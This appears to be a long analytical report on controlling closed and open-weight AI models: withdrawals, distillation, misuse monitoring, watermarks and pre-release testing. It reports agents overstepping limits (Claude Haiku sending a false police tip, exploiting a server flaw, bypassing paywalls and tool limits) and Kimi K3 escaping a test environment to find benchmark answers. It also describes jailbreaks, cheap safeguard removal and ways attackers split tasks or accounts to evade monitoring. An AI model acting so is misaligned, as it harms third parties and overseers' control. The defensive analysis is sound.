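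Anthropic was forced to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days after their release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order required a licence to export the models to any foreign person. A regional block would not have been enough, because the order also covered the many foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

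The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

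Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, the shutdown kept little dangerous capability from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

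No comparable order could have recalled gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from the platform Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI could ask Hugging Face to take the model down, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on. OpenAI could also publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

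### Who can switch it off

A provider that can fix a dangerous model can also take away a useful one. Fable 5's customers lost access to it without warning, though they had done nothing wrong. Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released for defensive work. Someone running a downloaded model doesn't face this risk, which is an advantage for a hospital or company that has built its systems around one model.

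Governments can also order a company to withdraw a closed model. The June order reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a clear and transparent legal process. It said the government's letter had given no specific details of the security concern.

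The terms for lifting the controls were also private. In the letter lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council argues that the next company to face such an order will have no public guidance on what the government expects. It proposes that the government publish its criteria, produce written findings before suspending a widely used model, and let emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government has new evidence.

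There is no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily other people could find them. The Amazon method would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic's role in writing the scale is a reason for outsiders to check it.

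The government has also influenced who gets a model before its release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government vetted the organisations that got early access to GPT-5.6. An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government. Just Security points out that the order explicitly created no licensing requirement, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public didn't know which models it covers.

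Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said that a system built on voluntary cooperation was never going to work for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The US government was able to shut off an American closed model in an evening, but it has no similar control over downloaded copies of a Chinese open-weight model.

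### Weight theft

All these controls assume that the weights stay with the developer, so theft would defeat them most completely. Banning the thief's account, improving the classifiers or withdrawing the hosted model would not affect the stolen copy. The thief would still need expensive hardware to run a very large model, but a government or a big company could afford it.

Weights can also leak without a break-in, as Stable Diffusion's did before Stability AI had planned to publish them. Managed access through downloads increases this risk, because every approved user holds a complete copy. Suppose that each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

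1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If each of 10 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model file (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. A single leak is enough to let everyone else copy the file.

Carter and Butchello point out that a competent person with a biological model's code and training data, and enough computing power, can train an equivalent model without the original weights. A developer that guards its weights but publishes the code and data is relying on the cost of training to keep the model closed.

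### Distillation

Someone with ordinary access to a model can also copy part of its ability through distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. They send the stronger model many requests, collect the answers and use them as training examples. They never get its weights, and their model will be good only at what the answers teach it. But the provider's filters, logs and account bans don't apply to the copy, and whether it refuses harmful requests depends on how its makers train it.

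Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did to make small versions of R1. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is more contentious, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but both companies' terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

These accusations come from competitors, and they don't establish how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. The question matters for safeguards because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. If distillation transfers much of a closed model's ability, some of what its provider keeps behind filters may end up in a file that anyone can download. Identity checks and usage limits can slow the collection of a closed model's answers, but withdrawing the model won't remove the answers already collected.

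### Rebuilding from a published description

A developer may keep its code and weights private but publish a scientific paper about how the model works. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from such descriptions. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, chose three tools:

- The first was a closed tool that designs small molecules, which they left unnamed for commercial reasons.
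- ProteinMPNN, published in 2022, proposes protein sequences that will fold into a given shape.
- RFdiffusion3, published in 2025, generates new protein structures. The test covered only its ability to generate the backbone of a single protein.

Each agent had 12 hours, one Nvidia A10 graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers supplied training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. They then calculated

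reproduction fidelity = 100 × rebuilt tool's score / original tool's score

on one measure for each tool. A fidelity of 100% means that the rebuilt tool matched the original on that measure, but it could still be worse in other ways. The table shows the average over three attempts, with the abstract alone and then with the full paper.

| Agent | Closed molecule tool, abstract / paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract / paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract / paper |
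|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% / 100.7% | 101.0% / 109.5% | 19.6% / 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% / 99.5% | 82.1% / 90.5% | 101.1% / 99.6% (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% / 99.2% | 87.1% / 92.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% / 99.9% | 67.9% / 76.7% | 2.1% / 18.2% |

Attempts cost an average of $12.73 for the molecule tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, including agent and processor use.

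The result for the molecule tool bears most directly on closed systems, because its code and weights have never been public. Every agent matched its score, even when given only the abstract. But it was the simplest of the three tools, and the score measured only the share of designs that were chemically valid molecules. At least 96.9% of the valid molecules were distinct, so the rebuilt tools weren't just repeating a few easy answers. A valid molecule may still have no useful biological effect, so the test doesn't show that the agents reproduced what makes the tool valuable.

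Memory may have helped the agent with ProteinMPNN, whose code is public. An AI judge found signs that the agent had recalled details of the original in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule tool. The official code reached 89% when run for the same 12 hours on the same kind of processor. Claude Opus 5 did better than that with the abstract alone, so it must have done more than reproduce the original code, but the experiment can't separate the effects of memory and skill.

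No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high scores by returning known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored 58% and 60%, but in each, at least 99 of the 100 proteins had no beta sheet, a common structural element found in 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100. The time limit may have been the main obstacle, because the official training code scored 0% under the same conditions.

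Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. Refusals would protect a closed tool only if every capable agent refused, and two of the four agents that completed the task, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are open-weight. Limiting the information given to agents didn't help much either. Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised average fidelity by 7.7 points for ProteinMPNN and made almost no difference for the molecule tool.

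The agents did not have to find their own training data, which may be the hardest part. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of DeepMind's protein-structure model, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. Once such data is public, others can quickly build comparable models. DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3 only to noncommercial users, but three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

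## Monitoring how models are used

A provider that hosts a model can keep records of how people use it. Monitoring means searching those records for patterns across requests, accounts and time. A real-time filter checks one exchange while the user waits and can block the answer. Monitoring usually happens after the user has the answer, but it can reveal misuse that no single message would. For example, a question about how one company's network is laid out could come from an employee, but hundreds of such questions about thirty companies in one night probably come from an intruder.

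### From a log entry to a closed account

The provider first logs each exchange, along with account details such as the email address, payment method and network location. A large service produces too much text for people to read, so a language model can summarise each conversation, and software searches the summaries for suspicious groups. Hits from the real-time filters are further evidence and become more useful as they accumulate.

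Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and an honest user sends 1,000 requests a month. That user will get a false flag about every other month. If false flags fall at random, the chance of five or more in one month is about 1 in 6,000. A user who misuses the model and triggers the filter on 5% of 1,000 requests will get about 50 flags. A threshold of five flags a month would catch this user and almost never catch the honest one.

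On a service with 10 million honest users, that threshold would still flag about 1,700 of them every month. False flags also fall more often on some honest users than others. A chemist whose work sets off the filter on 1% of requests would cross the threshold nearly every month. These numbers are illustrative. A provider therefore needs people to review flagged accounts before it closes them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that went through all these stages. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. A filter would only have blocked the request, but reviewers noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute and looked further.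 They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help with vaccines.

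There is no public count of the misuse such investigations find. For one study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on computer security. Automated safeguards detected some of them, and human investigators found others. The number does not show how many similar accounts went unnoticed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security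 professionals testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than a person could type them.

By then the campaign had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. In one typical break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

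Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect such operations earlier. These measures could not undo the thefts, and there was evidence that the group had handed lasting access to some victims' systems to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts would not remove that access.

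Outside security specialists questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but did not publish the calculation. People had built the software, chosen the targets and approved the important steps. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

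Critics also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Without them, outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's claims. The report also doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so readers can't work out how long the monitoring took to detect it. There is good evidence that monitoring stopped the group from using those accounts, but much weaker evidence that it did so quickly.

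### Misuse reports from 2026

By September 2026, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. One group, whose members included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about fifty organisations. Another, which Anthropic links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild any that was detected. Microsoft's earlier description of part of this campaign, which reached its targets through hotel Wi-Fi, gives Anthropic's account some outside support. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise.

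The table gives four other operations from the same report. All the figures are Anthropic's.

| Operation | Scale | Why it was hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps run by a studio in China | More than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and nothing in it revealed that the apps presented the characters as real people |
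| Buying goods for Russian government and defence customers | One account, working on five projects | Price enquiries and tender documents are routine office work |
| Hacking European political parties and media | A month of activity, with about 140,000 records taken from one campaign platform | The hacker used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests were mixed with the customers' own |
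| Distilling Claude for Alibaba's Qwen models | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July | The requests came from thousands of false accounts, and a second pool took over when Anthropic banned the first |

OpenAI's reports deal more with propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. One group produced social media comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills.

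OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October and covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) explains that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote much of what the centre published. The centre could carry on without ChatGPT even if OpenAI closed the operators' accounts.

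### What a provider can miss

A provider may learn little from reading one conversation at a time, as the dating apps show. Spreading misuse over many accounts causes a similar problem. If the person with 50 flags a month divided the same requests among 100 accounts, each account would average half a flag a month, the same as an honest user. The provider would then have to connect the accounts through payment details, network locations or timing. Anthropic says it now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

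Stolen access keys are harder to deal with because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Members of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer might first learn of the theft from a bill for unusually heavy use.

No provider can monitor what a user does on another company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. The virologists' platform automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor. Sharing findings between companies helps, but usually only after one of them has noticed something suspicious.

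Some customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator can't read the conversation later. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide its users' content, and after Anthropic's bans the virologists continued to reach Claude through other companies with the same arrangement. Anthropic argues that offering advanced biological capabilities safely will require keeping some data and verifying who users are.

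Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic's investigators found working passwords and internal code from Chinese companies in these requests, as well as surveillance data about one person followed by hundreds of cameras. If the accusation is true, the customers did not know that an American company could read any of this. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want a provider that keeps no records, or to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

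Public knowledge of what monitoring finds depends heavily on the providers, who choose which cases to publish and have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable ones, not typical ones. It found no misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

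### A false tip to the police

Monitoring can be slow even when a provider is watching its own tests. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

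Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including such form submissions. In the others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the practical effects to be minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

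Detecting and reporting the false tip took more than two months, even though Anthropic had set the task itself and could monitor everything the model did. Many of the usual excuses for slow detection don't apply, since no customer had asked for privacy and nobody was hiding behind false accounts. The site's spam filter prevented any harm to the murder investigation. A customer's agent could make the same kind of mistake, and the provider would have less reason to check for it.

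A system built to catch malicious users may also miss a model that misbehaves when its user means no harm. An instruction to try out some web pages would not look like misuse. To detect the problem, the monitoring system would have had to check what the model did on those pages and distinguish a form sent to the police from one sent to a shop.

### What outsiders can see of open-weight use

The developer of an open-weight model receives no record of how other people use the copies they run. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to study the models' risks or to know where to intervene. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

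Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they measure how often a model is copied, not how much it is used. One download may serve thousands of a hosting company's customers or sit unused on a disk. Automated systems may also download the same file repeatedly. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it omits any copies people share outside the platform.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers can monitor their own services, but each sees only its own traffic, and a customer who wants no records can run the model privately. One of the military researchers in Anthropic's September report, while using Claude to write software for targeting air defences, connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude account but had no control over the other model.

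Altered models that people share publicly provide another kind of evidence about how models are used. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These versions are available on the same public platforms as the originals.

That figure measures supply. It may include many versions of the same original, and some of the models may work badly. It also doesn't show why anyone wanted a model with its safeguards removed, since a novelist annoyed by refusals and a person planning an attack would download the same file.

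Tests can at least show what such models will do. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to prevent terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models in July 2026. Two were publicly available models that other people had stripped of their safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorist activity. Across all 27 models, about a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. The testers asked each question once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so a persistent user might get more help.

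Open-weight models were not always less safe than closed ones as released, since the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest alongside Anthropic's Claude. Models complied with 17% of requests that openly declared a harmful purpose, but with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. These results don't measure how often real terrorists use models whose safeguards have been removed.

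Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools. Such cases usually come to light through arrests and trials, months or years later. The recorded cases may also understate the use of open-weight models, because police can ask the provider of a hosted chatbot for its records, but a suspect who runs a model privately may have the only record, if one was kept at all.

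### Abuse images

The strongest evidence of harm from modified open-weight models concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite other researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed.

This misuse leaves evidence that dangerous advice usually doesn't. Someone who shares an illegal image puts it where investigators may find it, whereas someone who gets help with a weapon can read the answer and delete it. Even so, investigators see only the images that people share or that police recover, and they may struggle to identify which model made an image. The finding is therefore good evidence that people misuse altered image models, but it doesn't show how many people do so. It also can't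 be applied directly to text models, where the equivalent harm is much harder to observe.

### Watermarks and ancestry

If investigators find an altered model, they may want to know which original it came from. A developer can prepare for this by putting a watermark in the weights. In one design, the developer chooses a secret message of zeros and ones, and a secret list of numbers for each digit. During training, an extra term in the loss nudges the weights until the following rule spells out the message:

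digitᵢ = 1 if kᵢ · w > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here w is a list of weights from some part of the model, and kᵢ is the secret list for digit i. Because the model has so many weights, it can carry the message with hardly any change in its answers. An unmarked model would match each digit about half the time by luck, so the chance that it would match all 64 is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. The developer can therefore be confident that a model with the full message is a copy.

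Reading this kind of watermark requires the weights, but another kind can be checked through a hosted service. The developer trains the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then asks the service that question. The answer could reveal that a company is offering one model under another's name, but only if the company is passing questions to the marked model at the time. Further training can weaken either kind of watermark.

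Investigators can also trace a model's ancestry without a watermark. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model keeps a strong resemblance to its original. A simple measure is the cosine between their weights:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

In this formula, a and b are the two models' weights, listed in the same order. The result is close to 1 for an original and a lightly fine-tuned copy, and close to 0 for models trained from different random starting points. Researchers can use the similarities between many models to draw a family tree, which may show that hundreds of versions with their safeguards removed descend from one release.

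The method has gaps. A model made by combining several others has more than one parent. A distilled model need not share any weights with the model it imitates, so comparing weights would not reveal Alibaba's alleged use of Claude, even if Anthropic and Alibaba both allowed the comparison.

A family tree of models can help establish whose model caused an incident and which releases people alter most often, but it doesn't show who is running the models or what they ask. A watermark doesn't send anything back to the developer either. To collect usage data from copies, a developer would have to supply separate software, and anyone with the weights could run the model without that software.

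## Judging whether weights can be released

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it and will learn little about how people use it, so the developer has to do most of the risk assessment before release. Testing the model in the form people will download is not enough, because results such as how often it refuses unsafe requests no longer hold once someone alters it. Wallace and colleagues point out that the developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from refusal rates.

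Besides removing refusals, an attacker can train the model further in a dangerous subject, which could make it better at that subject than the version the developer tested. The safety gap measures only the capability that the safeguards suppressed, so a developer deciding whether to release the weights also needs to estimate how much capability an attacker could add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

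Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two models as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise who can collect specialist training data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't afford to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system and did not release the altered models.

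They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to look things up with a web browser while answering specialist questions. The table compares the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

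| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
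| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have concluded that the model was no help. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

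SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Training for computer security gave a different result. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals made no difference, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

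Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

OpenAI classes a model as High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The margin in biology may have been narrow, since OpenAI had decided only weeks earlier to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability.

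Wallace and colleagues may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Their specialist training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Later attackers will have better methods and cheaper computing to apply to the same weights. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and SecureBio's tests provided a partial outside check.

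### What later developers have published

Developers of later open-weight models seem to have published nothing as thorough. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the resulting model with a version trained without those cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and the version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

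The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than the model it replaced. The comparison measures only what the cuts removed, not how easily someone with the weights could train the missing skill back in, which a worst-case test would measure. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

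Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese company Z.ai, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's findings, reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is little more than a thousandth of the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

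Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from the conclusion that open ones are dangerous. But anyone with the weights and the money could repeat its test, while outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's comparison because it used an unreleased version.

### Staged release and Kimi K3

In a staged release, the developer offers hosted or partner access before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while the developer still can.

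Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, opening a hosted version on July 16, 2026 and promising the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an assessment of the model's hacking ability.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

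The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 didn't achieve this for any flaw, while the most capable models did for 20 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but Kimi K3 had few such safeguards to switch off. The public would therefore find the American models harder to misuse than their scores suggest.

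UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the target. One success in ten therefore suggests that the model could attack a small, badly defended network once someone had given it a way in, but it is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended one. The institutes also tested the model as hosted and did not try to train it further.

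Moonshot had four days between this assessment and its deadline. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence. A licence may deter a company that wants to stay within the law, but not a criminal. Eleven days of hosting was also too short to reveal everything of interest about the model. In August, according to Constantin, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

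Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company wanted to test the model's safety first because it had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai had trained the model to do this. In August 2026, the company gave only selected security partners access to it in controlled environments.

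By early September anyone could download the weights. CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Their findings could still help defenders prepare, but they came too late to affect the release. Anthropic easily got past the safeguards the model had after Z.ai's delay. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but it doesn't make the weights safer unless the developer acts on what it finds.

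### Split deployment and hardware locking

A developer could also publish a model while keeping some control over it. In split deployment, users download part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The downloaded part can't answer requests by itself, so the developer can still cut off a user. But users would depend on the developer's servers, which many people choose open weights to avoid. A skilled user might also be able to train a replacement for the missing part.

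Hardware locking means encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved chips, which hold the key. Users could then run the model privately, and the chip could block changes to the weights. This protection would last until someone extracted the key or the decrypted weights. After that, copies would spread like those of any other open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

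The case for or against releasing a model's weights depends largely on how its abilities compare with those of models people can already use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that in computer security, recent open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

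AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models that had similar scores and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lower end of the range therefore comes from short tasks and the upper end from long attacks. AISI has more confidence in the short-task results because it has few simulated networks to test on. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls partway through a long attack lacks the hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

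AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its estimate of the gap is probably slightly too high. The estimate covers only computer security. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The first evidence on that point came within months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap by combining several benchmarks into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model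 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

The narrowing that AISI found in computer security does not hold across all kinds of ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the average gap had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in the first part of 2026. The four-month gap corresponded to about eight points on their index, similar to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

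AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Project Glasswing gave its partners this kind of head start, which AISI estimates lasts about 4 to 7 months. That is long enough to patch a browser, but many hospitals and factories take longer to replace old equipment.

### The marginal-risk argument

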